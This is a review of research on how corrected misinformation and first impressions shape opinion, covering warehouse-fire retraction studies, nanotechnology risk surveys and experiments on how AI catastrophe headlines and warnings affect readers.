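Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988) ran the first experiments on the continued influence effect. In a later version by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdrew this claim. Participants then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Many mentioned the liquids, although they could have answered without doing so. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this happens even among people who demonstrably remember the correction.

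*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* explains that a correction usually reduces people's reliance on a false claim, but that they often still rely on it more than people who never saw it.

Two teams have pooled such experiments, with very different results. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. People who saw only the false claim differed from people who never saw it by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary), a very large effect. People who saw the claim and a correction still differed by 0.75 to 1.06, about a third as much. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the remaining effect was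 a correlation of only 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant.

The difference may be partly due to the kind of study each team included. In an invented scenario, the false claim is almost all that a participant knows, so it has a huge effect, and a third of that is still large. Most people who read about the drone had already seen films, headlines and arguments about AI, so one more story would have moved them much less, and the effect left after the correction would also be small, at least for each reader. Neither figure can safely be treated as typical for AI news.

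### Feelings that outlast the facts

The warehouse experiments measure what people infer, but a first reaction to AI news is largely a feeling. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, separated the two using Chinese characters. They taught 19 Stanford students who knew no Chinese the English meanings of 20 characters, ten pleasant, such as "peace", and ten unpleasant, such as "disease". The students then saw the characters in pairs and chose the one they preferred from each. After a one-minute break, they learned from the computer that the meanings had been wrong and were taught new, neutral ones, such as "calendar". When they chose again from new pairs, they still tended to prefer the characters whose original meanings were pleasant.

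The students learned the new meanings, so their beliefs had changed more than their preferences had. But the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the leftover feeling was. Someone choosing within two seconds between the characters for "calendar" and "long" has almost nothing else to go on, so even a very faint feeling could decide the choice. Liking a character with a dull meaning is also not an error.

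Sherman and Kim describe a more serious example from medicine. Women with suspicious mammograms still reported substantial anxiety about breast cancer after further tests found no cancer. Some of this anxiety, too, may be reasonable, because the scare could have reminded them of a danger that every woman faces to some degree.

In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found the same gap between belief and attitude in politics and called it a "belief echo". She showed people a damaging false claim about an invented candidate and immediately corrected it for some of them. Those people believed the correction but still thought less of the candidate than people who had never seen the claim. Thorson concluded that the bad feeling could linger automatically, or that people could reason that a candidate who attracts one accusation probably deserves others. A reader of the drone story could likewise reason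 that the Air Force would not have needed to deny it unless something similar was going on.

Later experiments have not reliably reproduced Thorson's result. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments on impressions of a person, each using a different false claim. Every claim strongly damaged impressions before it was retracted. After the retraction, one experiment showed a small remaining effect and two showed none, and the pooled evidence was still inconclusive. Because these experiments directly tested whether a retracted accusation still affects how people see someone, they should make us less confident in Thorson's result, at least as a general rule.

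In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* (2021), corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative false claims by the same amount. Only the negative claims still affected attitudes afterward, because they had influenced them more to begin with. If AI news works the same way, a withdrawn scare would keep affecting attitudes more than a withdrawn reassurance, even if people were no more resistant to its correction.

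### Whether an emotional story is harder to correct

Fear might make a report like the drone story harder to correct. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Apai tested this idea in 2011 in three experiments that used reports of an invented plane crash. The Association for Psychological Science later summarized the experiments in *Piecing Together the Flight 370 Narrative*. Some participants first read that terrorists had caused the crash, and others read that bad weather had. Everyone then read that the real cause was a faulty fuel tank.

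Participants reported stronger feelings after the terrorist version, but the correction was no less effective. In all three experiments, they relied on the withdrawn cause to about the same extent whether it was terrorism or the weather.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening claims are harder to correct. The researchers chose a moderate level of emotion, like that of real news, so the result is relevant to an ordinary headline about AI. The result does not contradict Sherman and Kim, though, because Ecker and colleagues measured what people concluded about the crash. A participant could stop blaming terrorists for this crash and still feel more nervous about flying. Every participant also learned the real cause of the crash, and explaining the real cause is one of the most effective ways to correct a false claim. Perhaps emotion matters more when a correction does not include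 another explanation.

### Why corrections fall short

Researchers have proposed several reasons why withdrawn claims keep their influence, and each leads to a different prediction about the drone.

One explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap in the reader's mental picture of the event, which psychologists call a situation model. Once the claim about flammable liquids is withdrawn, the warehouse fire has no explanation, and people may prefer a wrong one to none. Experiments support this, since people rely less on the false claim when the correction gives another cause. Hey and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2026 by asking participants how they understood the waterworks story, once after the accusation and again after its retraction. Participants whose second account kept more of the accusation agreed with it more in the final test.

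The gap explanation fits the drone story badly. The warehouse fire still needs a cause after the retraction, but if no simulation took place, only the colonel's remarks are left to explain. If the gap explanation is right, people should have found the drone story easier to give up than the warehouse story.

Alternatively, people may store both the claim and its correction but remember the claim more easily. Ecker and colleagues have found stronger effects when the false claim is more familiar. Many people probably came across the drone story several times, and a drone that kills its operator is easier to remember than an update about a thought experiment. If this explanation is right, the story's influence would grow over the following months as people forgot the correction.

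Hey and colleagues found evidence that memory failure is not the whole explanation. The credibility of the sources affected participants' judgments only when they learned it before reading each statement, and had no effect when they learned it afterwards, even well before the final questions. If people had simply failed to retrieve the right information at the end, learning about the sources late should still have helped them tell good claims from bad. The researchers' own account does not explain all the effects they report, so memory may still play a part.

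People may also distrust whoever issues the correction. Madsen and colleagues argued that such distrust can be rational, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story. Hamilton's withdrawal was harder to dismiss because he had told the story himself, though a determined doubter could suppose that his superiors had made him retract it.

Finally, the feeling may survive, as it did for the Chinese characters. Sherman and Kim mention an experiment on patients with severe memory loss from a brain disorder. Twenty days after seeing photographs of men described as good or bad, the patients still liked the "good" men more, though they remembered none of the descriptions. A healthy reader of AI news might similarly keep a vague dislike of military AI long after forgetting the drone, and a correction would no longer remind her where the dislike came from.

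### Corrections that work better

The best-supported advice is to deny the false claim and also explain what really happened. Readers told only that there was no such simulation are left wondering why an officer described one. The programmer Willison (2023), who had copied the society's account onto his blog on 1 June, later added a line explaining that the story was a thought experiment meant to show how such things could go wrong. Hey and colleagues note, however, that an alternative explanation weakens the influence of the original claim but often does not remove it.

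Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, and worse when that source was credible, when people had seen the claim repeatedly, or when the correction came late. Hamilton corrected the drone story himself within a day of the headlines, but he was a senior officer with direct responsibility for the subject, and thousands of people had already repeated the claim. The result from Hey and colleagues suggests that editors could make a small improvement by naming the source first, as in "The colonel who told the story now says it never happened", because readers may make little use of a source's credibility if they learn of it only afterwards.

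Warnings can help as well. Ross and colleagues gave some students an ordinary debriefing, and with others they also discussed how first impressions persist after the evidence for them has gone. That discussion generally removed the students' false beliefs about themselves. *Vaccination against misinformation* (2022) found that warning people about misinformation in advance, known as inoculation, reduced its influence after a retraction. A newspaper can't easily discuss this with each reader, but it could add a warning to a correction: "If you read our first version, you may still feel that drones like this exist. We have no evidence that they do."

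In an experiment on corrections in journalism, Peter and Koch (2015) found that people who formed a judgment while reading were less likely to let the error influence their attitudes than people who judged later from memory. A reader who sees a correction to an alarming story about AI could therefore reduce the story's influence by asking herself how worried she is now, before she moves on to the next item.

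Removing the feeling is harder. In their last study, Sherman and Kim found that neutral information left the old preference in place, but information with the opposite emotional tone changed it. Calming people after a false alarm might therefore take good news as well as the withdrawal of the bad news. There was little honest good news to offer in June 2023, since Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible. Inventing reassurance about military drones to cancel the fright would replace one unsupported feeling with another.

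None of this helps readers who never see the correction. Editors can reach more readers by changing the headline and first paragraph of the original page, where old links lead, than by publishing a second article and leaving the first unchanged. This won't change screenshots of the original, but it gives anyone who looks up the story a chance to find out that it was false.

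## How first impressions of nanotechnology shaped later judgments

In the mid-2000s most people had heard almost nothing about nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, where familiar substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. Manufacturers were using it in sunscreen and stain-resistant clothing, and some scientists worried about what the particles might do in people's lungs. Researchers could therefore watch public opinion form almost from nothing, which is harder with AI because most people saw it in films long before they used it.

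An early reaction to nanotechnology came from Berkeley, California, which in December 2006 ordered facilities that make or use nanoparticles to report how they would handle them safely. This was the first such rule in the United States. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues recount in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2007) that the city's hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology until the University of California proposed a laboratory for it. The city's questions began with "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" Its advisers found that scientists were only beginning to understand the health effects, and officials decided to be cautious.

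Kahan and colleagues suspect that a quick emotional reaction drove the decision, but a calm official who knew nothing about a substance might also start by asking companies to report on it.

### Opinions without information

Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,850 American adults online in the second half of December 2006. About 1,500 read only two neutral sentences explaining what nanotechnology is. Before that day, 53% had heard nothing at all about it, 28% had heard just a little and only 5% had heard a lot. Even so, 89% gave an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits, with 53% saying the benefits would be greater and 36% saying the risks would be.

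The way the question was asked probably produced some of these opinions. In an earlier national poll by Peter Hart Research Associates, which did not first explain the word "nanotechnology", about 47% of people were unsure. Kahan and colleagues think the two-sentence explanation in their own survey accounts for most of the difference. Many of the 89% may have had no view until someone asked for one, in which case their answers were first reactions.

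The survey also asked "How would you say nanotechnology makes you feel?", with five answers from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers first predicted each person's view of the risks from 15 other characteristics, including age, sex, education, politics, worry about other environmental dangers and prior knowledge of nanotechnology. These accounted for 18% of the differences in people's views. Adding the feeling raised the figure to 29%. The feeling was the strongest single predictor, about twice as strong as prior knowledge.

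As with the affect-heuristic surveys, this doesn't show that the feeling came first. People answered both questions within the same ten minutes, and the questions may partly measure the same thing.

People who worried more about global warming and nuclear power felt worse about nanotechnology, and people who had heard more about it felt better. But everything Kahan and colleagues measured explained just 17% of the differences in feeling. Since nanotechnology was so unfamiliar, they can only guess that many participants were reacting to the word "technology".

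### What balanced information did

The other 350 or so participants read two more paragraphs before giving their opinions. One described benefits, such as stronger materials, better treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other described possible risks, including harm from breathing in the particles and invisible monitoring devices that could threaten privacy. The order of the two paragraphs was random.

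Kahan and colleagues expected people to interpret these paragraphs according to their values, a tendency they call cultural cognition. They placed each participant on two scales based on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas. The first runs from hierarchists, who accept a society with fixed ranks and privileges, to egalitarians, who want people to have equal shares whatever their race, sex or class. The second runs from individualists, who want people to make their own way without interference, to communitarians, who want society to secure everyone's basic needs. The theory predicts that hierarchists and individualists will play down the dangers of industry, because taking them seriously would justify restricting business or challenging the people in charge. It also predicts that egalitarians and communitarians, who already distrust industry, will take the dangers more seriously.

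The table shows average opinions on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

| Group | Read only what nanotechnology is | Also read about benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Both hierarchical and individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 |
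| Both egalitarian and communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information did not change the overall average, but it moved people with different values in opposite directions. Among people who read only the description, hierarchical individualists were slightly less favourable than egalitarian communitarians. Among people who read the extra paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were the more favourable group by about a quarter of a point. The published version, *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), reports the same pattern.

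These shifts are small and the evidence for them is moderate. If the four combined types were about equal in size, each had only about 90 people in the informed group, so chance could move an average by a tenth of a point. The split between individualists and communitarians met the usual threshold for statistical significance, though on a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction, and the split between hierarchists and egalitarians met only a looser threshold. Democrats and Republicans also moved apart, by an amount that would arise about 11% of the time if information had no such effect. Kahan and colleagues wrote that this made the effect 89% likely to be real, which misreads the statistic.

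Differences in values may also explain the split. The survey asked whether risks outweigh benefits, and the answer depends on what a person cares about as well as on the facts. Someone who values privacy highly could read about invisible monitoring devices, understand the paragraph exactly as her neighbour does, and reasonably give the opposite answer. Kahan and colleagues argue that their result can't be explained if people weigh risks rationally, but it can be if some of the disagreement was about values.

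### Familiarity did not make people favourable

Several earlier surveys found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, and some researchers inferred that the public would come to like it as information spread. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this inference in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*. Among people who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47% of people who had heard little or nothing.

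But reading about nanotechnology did not move people unfamiliar with it towards the views of those who were familiar with it. The unfamiliar group's average was 2.51 whether or not they had read the paragraphs. The familiar group was also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, the internet and gay marriage, which learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have caused. More likely, something else made them both relaxed about risks and curious about new science.

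Education, sex, race and individualist values helped predict who had heard of nanotechnology. The researchers estimated that a strongly individualist white man with a doctorate had a 63% chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10% for an otherwise average African American. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan explains that people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies before others.

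Participants read only two paragraphs, so the experiment can't rule out that years of reading would make people more favourable. But it is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people who know more about AI are less afraid of it, or more afraid, because their first attitude may have determined how much they learned.

### First opinions that researchers assigned

The people in Kahan's experiment already held their values, and nobody measured each person's opinion before they read the paragraphs. To test whether a first opinion changes how people interpret later facts, researchers have to give similar people different first opinions. The political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen did this in 2011 with carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon that could improve solar cells, among other things) and genetically modified food.

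The experiment used opposing frames for each technology. For nanotubes, a favourable frame stressed energy and an unfavourable one stressed unknown effects on health. Some participants received only a frame, while others also received a supporting factual claim from a study. A frame alone moved opinions about as much as the same frame with a factual claim, and the facts mattered no more than background factors such as people's values.

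About ten days later, some participants returned and judged new favourable, unfavourable and neutral information. People who had first seen a favourable frame found the favourable information more convincing and the unfavourable information less so, and they tended to interpret the neutral information as favourable. People who had first seen an unfavourable frame did the reverse. The bias appeared mainly in people who had formed a clear opinion the first time.

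Some of this could be reasonable, since a person who has good evidence that a technology is safe should be more suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. But a frame without facts gives readers very little evidence, and these readers were assigned their frames at random. People who began with the same knowledge ended up disagreeing about the quality of the same study because of what they had read ten days before. Treating neutral information as support for an earlier impression is even harder to justify.

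A first reaction to AI news would matter more if it also changed how people read later reports. Each new report would then seem to confirm the reaction, and so could renew a feeling that might otherwise fade.

### How long the first frame lasts

Other experiments suggest that the effects of first frames often fade. Dennis Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people opposing messages about political issues. The messages cancelled each other out when they arrived together, but when days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. If one of these people saw an alarming story about nanotubes in March and a reassuring one in April, they would be reassured in April, and the order of the stories would matter more than their content.

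By contrast, people who deliberately evaluated the messages as they received them kept their first opinion and gave too much weight to the earlier message. This complicates Peter and Koch's finding that forming a judgment while reading protects people from errors that a newspaper later corrects. When neither message is false, the same habit may make the first one's influence last.

*How long do news framing effects last* (2016), a review by Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese, found that most studies report effects that continue beyond the first exposure. How long they last depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames. In an earlier framing study, Lecheler and de Vreese had asked participants for their opinions again after one day, one week and two weeks. The effect faded surprisingly little, and it lasted longest in people with a moderate knowledge of politics, who may know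 enough to understand a frame but not enough to argue with it.

The review fits Chong and Druckman's result better than it first seems. A frame's effect can last two weeks if nothing contradicts it and still be overridden by the next message. "Beyond the first exposure" can also mean only a day or a week. Researchers who found no lasting effect may have been less likely to publish.

These experiments differ from real news in two ways. First, most of them show people a frame only once. Lecheler and Keer report that some scholars criticize such experiments for missing how framing accumulates, since readers of real news meet the same angle repeatedly. Second, the researchers choose what people read. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let participants in a health care policy experiment choose information for themselves over time. The first frame's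 effect did not fade as usual. People held on to the opinion they had formed from it and rejected later frames, much as they did when the researchers repeated the first frame to them.

A first impression is most likely to last when a person forms a firm opinion from it, meets the same message repeatedly, and either never sees the other side or can avoid it. It tends to fade in people who weren't paying much attention and later come across a different message. Most people who read the word "nanotechnology" once in a newspaper were probably in the second group.

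Communicators may be able to weaken one kind of first impression in advance. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) tested warnings about attempts to politicize the science of carbon nanotubes and of fracking (breaking up rock with pressurized fluid to extract gas or oil). In national samples of Americans, warnings given beforehand reduced the effect of politicization and made people respond more to information about what scientists agree on. The study tested warnings about a particular tactic, so it doesn't show that people can be as well prepared for ordinary alarming news.

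### A first feeling or a group identity

In experiments by Kahan and by Druckman and Bolsen, people's views of nanotechnology moved further apart after they read the same facts about it. This could have happened because people interpreted the facts to suit their first feelings about the technology. They could also have interpreted the facts to suit the group they belong to, because it is uncomfortable to disagree with friends and allies about what is dangerous.

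Kahan's data support identity more than first feelings as the cause of the split he found. The groups had almost the same opinions before reading the paragraphs, so they had little to defend. Hierarchical people initially felt slightly worse about nanotechnology than egalitarian people did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If the paragraphs had simply strengthened first feelings, hierarchical people should have become more worried, but they became less worried. Individualists fit the first-feeling explanation better, since they felt slightly better about nanotechnology at the start and became more favourable.

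Druckman and Bolsen, by contrast, randomly assigned the frame each person saw, so the two groups had roughly the same mix of values. Identity therefore can't explain why one group later judged the same information differently from the other. Identity and initial framing each seem able to divide people largely on their own, but we can't tell from either experiment which matters more outside the laboratory.

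If group identity strongly shaped how people treat evidence, we might expect people with strong political views to change their minds much less than others. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, which included two studies with 6,181 Americans. The researchers disagreed with each other and designed the studies together so that none of them could pick the method that suited their own theory. Some had argued that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, some that the two sides are equally rigid, and some that people at both extremes are more rigid.

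The team listed 44 ways earlier researchers had measured rigidity and unanimously judged only one to be fair, which was how far people shift a belief when they see evidence for it. They then pretested political statements on 2,012 people to find pairs that would favour neither side. One statement in a pair might say that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the other that state economies do better under Republican governors. They also chose sources, such as universities, that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally.

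Politics made very little difference. Conservatives changed their beliefs less than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations, so in a random pair of one conservative and one liberal, the conservative would be more rigid about 51 times in 100. Political extremity had a similarly small and not entirely consistent link with rigidity. Bowes and colleagues conclude that broad claims that ideology is strongly associated with belief updating are probably unjustified.

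This counts against the popular idea that committed partisans ignore evidence. It is weaker evidence against cultural cognition, which predicts that all groups favour facts that suit them, so no group need be more stubborn overall than another. The team also chose sources that both sides trusted, which removed one of the main ways identity might affect judgment. Kahan and colleagues argue that people give more credit to information from those who share their values, so a liberal who accepts a finding from a neutral university might reject it from a conservative politician. The statements were also about familiar political disputes, whereas few people in 2006 knew which side their group was supposed to take on nanotechnology.

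Together, these studies suggest that identity influences judgments only under some conditions. It can divide people quickly when they can tell what holding a view would imply about them, but it doesn't stop most people from changing their minds. Kahan's readers had to work out the link between a view and their identity from two balanced paragraphs, which may be why their views shifted so little. A first feeling doesn't depend on that link, so it may matter more when a subject is new and no group has taken a position on it.

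### How opinion turned out, and where AI differs

Kahan and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become a lasting political conflict, as nuclear power had, though they said this was not inevitable. It doesn't seem to have happened. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans, answers from 2006 and 2010 show little political or religious division over nanotechnology. The same survey shows clear divisions over human evolution and stem cell research, and a political division over climate change. Berkeley's rule did not lead to a national dispute over nanoparticles either.

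The most likely reason is that most people never had to take a side. Nanotechnology reached them inside ordinary products and rarely made the front page, so they had few chances to hear the first framing repeated or to learn what people like them were supposed to think. The experiment probably detected a real tendency, but it made people pay attention to a subject they otherwise ignored. A forecast from a survey experiment assumes that this attention will continue, but in this case it did not.

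Attention to AI has continued, and many people use it every day. They can compare an alarming headline with their own experience of a chatbot, whereas nobody could check a claim about nanoparticles by using a sunscreen that contained them. That experience is a good test of some claims, such as whether chatbots make mistakes, but a much weaker test of whether a more capable system could escape human control. Using a helpful chatbot might therefore reassure people about a danger that their experience tells them little about.

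People also see far more news about AI, both frightening and cheerful. If the framing experiments are a guide, casual readers should change their views with the latest story, while people who care about the subject and choose their own reading may keep their first view and gather support for it.

The group cues for AI also differ from those for nanotechnology. A warning about nanoparticles sounded like a familiar argument between environmentalists and industry, so people could guess from their values which side to take. Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who build it. An individualist who usually dismisses complaints about business may listen when a chief executive makes them, and an egalitarian who distrusts large companies may suspect the same warning is a sales pitch. Politicians have also taken positions on AI, and a partisan gap in worry about it has begun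 to appear in American polls. The political cues that nanotechnology lacked may therefore now be arriving after many people have already formed a first opinion.

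## What AI headlines and warnings do to readers

Several teams have shown people headlines, articles or slogans about the dangers of AI and measured the effects. Some tested whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes, and others looked for the best campaign message. Nearly all questioned people within minutes of reading, so their results describe first reactions.

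### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest of these tests, three online experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would see different subjects but similar writing. Participants saw either no headlines (the control group) or five on one theme: catastrophe, present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, or the benefits of AI.

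The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people. All were Americans except for 1,500 Britons in May, and nobody could take part twice. Participants judged catastrophes, present harms and benefits in up to three ways:

- *Capability*: how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- *Likelihood*: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
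- *Impact*: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The February experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that people might be mixing up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so they added the other two questions.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the 69 hypotheses tested.

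| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
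| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading five alarming headlines about AI catastrophe in a row made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but the change was modest, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not reliably lower concern about present harms on any question, and in February they raised it a little.

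The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In June the same question showed a small rise, and the reported p-value implies that the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely. The June result deserves more weight because the experiment was larger and each person rated every statement, whereas in May each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each type. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, and nobody has explained why.

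People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and thought present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, which is strange because the catastrophes included human extinction. Many were probably giving a general impression, as in the German survey, where people saw AI supervision of their private lives as a greater personal risk than the destruction of humanity.

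Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that catastrophe headlines change what readers say immediately afterwards. The two researchers report no later survey of the same people, so the experiments don't show whether the change lasts a week.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the common complaint that warnings about AI's existential risks distract people from its present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from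 more immediate problems.

One version of the complaint is that a reader who worries about extinction worries less about biased hiring software. The experiments are good evidence against this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that worries about AI normally rise together. In February, catastrophe headlines made people slightly more concerned about present harms, which fits that view, but the effect was smaller and uncertain in June.

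The other version of the distraction argument concerns institutions. A parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings must choose between subjects, and a research funder can't spend the same money twice. Participants in the experiments didn't have to choose, because they could give every danger a high rating. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented social and environmental harms.

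*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that talk of extinction distracts politicians into three steps. Politicians must be focusing on future developments, the talk must have caused that focus, and the focus must reduce their work on current harms. The paper finds little support for the argument as a whole, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside the discussion of extinction. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Testing this would require comparing similar countries or agencies that heard different amounts of such talk.

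Hoes described the result more cautiously than the title of her article does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

### Fear, hope and a mixture

Warnings about the same danger can frighten people or encourage them. Johanna Roniger tested the difference in her Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or they escape control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasized promising work to reduce them,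 and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

| What Roniger measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How high people thought the risk was | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the government regulates medicines | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no reliable difference between them |
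| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Highest after the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fearful and the hopeful article |

The fearful article had its clearest effect at the ends of the scale. It cut the share of people who called the risk extremely low to a third of the control group's share, and raised the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%, though most readers still did not call it extremely high. If the four groups were equal in size, with about 300 people each, the increase was from about 6 people to about 27.

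The fearful article, which contained no good news, frightened readers more than the others did, but they found it less credible, which partly offset its effect. Support for regulation was at least as high among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they found it more believable and thought regulation more likely to work. According to an automated summary on the forum where Roniger published her results, hope creates greater support for regulation, but the differences between the articles were too small to show that.

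Fear was associated with more support for a pause in AI development, and hope with less. These emotions did not necessarily distort readers' judgment, since someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on safety has a better reason to let development continue than someone who has read only about the dangers.

Roniger urges caution about her results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and found it hard to choose between statistical methods. She also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles could have produced the results, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. Her explanations depend on the feelings participants reported after reading, and people who were already worried about AI may have reported more fear. The result that fear raises perceived risk is the most secure, because it appeared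 on every measure of extinction risk she used.

### What fear does to other judgments of AI

Fear from one article could affect how people judge other things about AI. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger tested this in Germany in August 2025 (*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 2026). In one experiment, 868 people read a news article about AI and labour shortages that emphasized either progress or risk. They reported their feelings, then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject, devices that connect brains to computers. The article's emphasis did not directly affect how they rated the chatbot. People who read about risk were more afraid, and more fearful people trusted the chatbot less, but this accounted for a difference in trust of only about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale.

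In the other experiment, 862 people read about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. When the articles described the chatbot in neutral terms, one that stressed progress raised trust in AI by 0.43 points compared with one that stressed risk, and neither fear nor hope explained the difference. When the articles also called the chatbot precise and objective, or warm and empathetic, the researchers' estimates imply that the advantage of the progress version almost disappeared (−0.05 and +0.03 points, respectively). The words used to describe a chatbot may therefore matter about as much as whether the article stresses progress or risk.

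In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 students in China invented social media posts that criticized AI, attributed to invented opinion leaders. Some posts used strong emotional language and others used milder language. The strongly emotional posts made the students more anxious about AI, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the writer seemed to have little expertise and by 1.0 when the writer seemed to be an expert. Yet the students also rated AI as slightly more useful after the emotional posts (4.83 against 4.52).

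The affect heuristic predicts the opposite, since a bad feeling about AI should make it seem less useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that the students distrusted experts or became more cautious. Alternatively, a furious post may make AI sound powerful and therefore useful. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Every post was negative, so there was no neutral condition for comparison, and the students rated AI after each of 24 posts, which may have made them respond to small differences between posts.

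In a US experiment, a negative text about AI's effects on the environment also worsened people's view of what AI will do to humanity. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 people either no text or a short negative or positive text about AI's environmental effects. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of those effects by 29 points and the positive text raised it by 21. The negative text also lowered their view of what AI will do to humanity by about 11 points, while the positive text made no clear difference to it. Brodeur and colleagues note that the texts themselves may explain this contrast, because the negative one was about AI in general and the positive one was mainly about energy-saving buildings.

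The negative text raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points, so an alarming text can change people's beliefs a great deal but their policy views much less. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Every text, positive or negative, also made people feel slightly less informed about the subject, perhaps because they learned that it had two sides.

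### Jobs and children, or extinction

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject for a public warning, whatever its tone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns should talk about harms close to people's lives. The four authors work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to find out how to mobilize the public.

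In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers used these choices to calculate a relative score for each message.

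Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most population groups. Their best rank was fourth of the six themes, among people aged 18 to 24.

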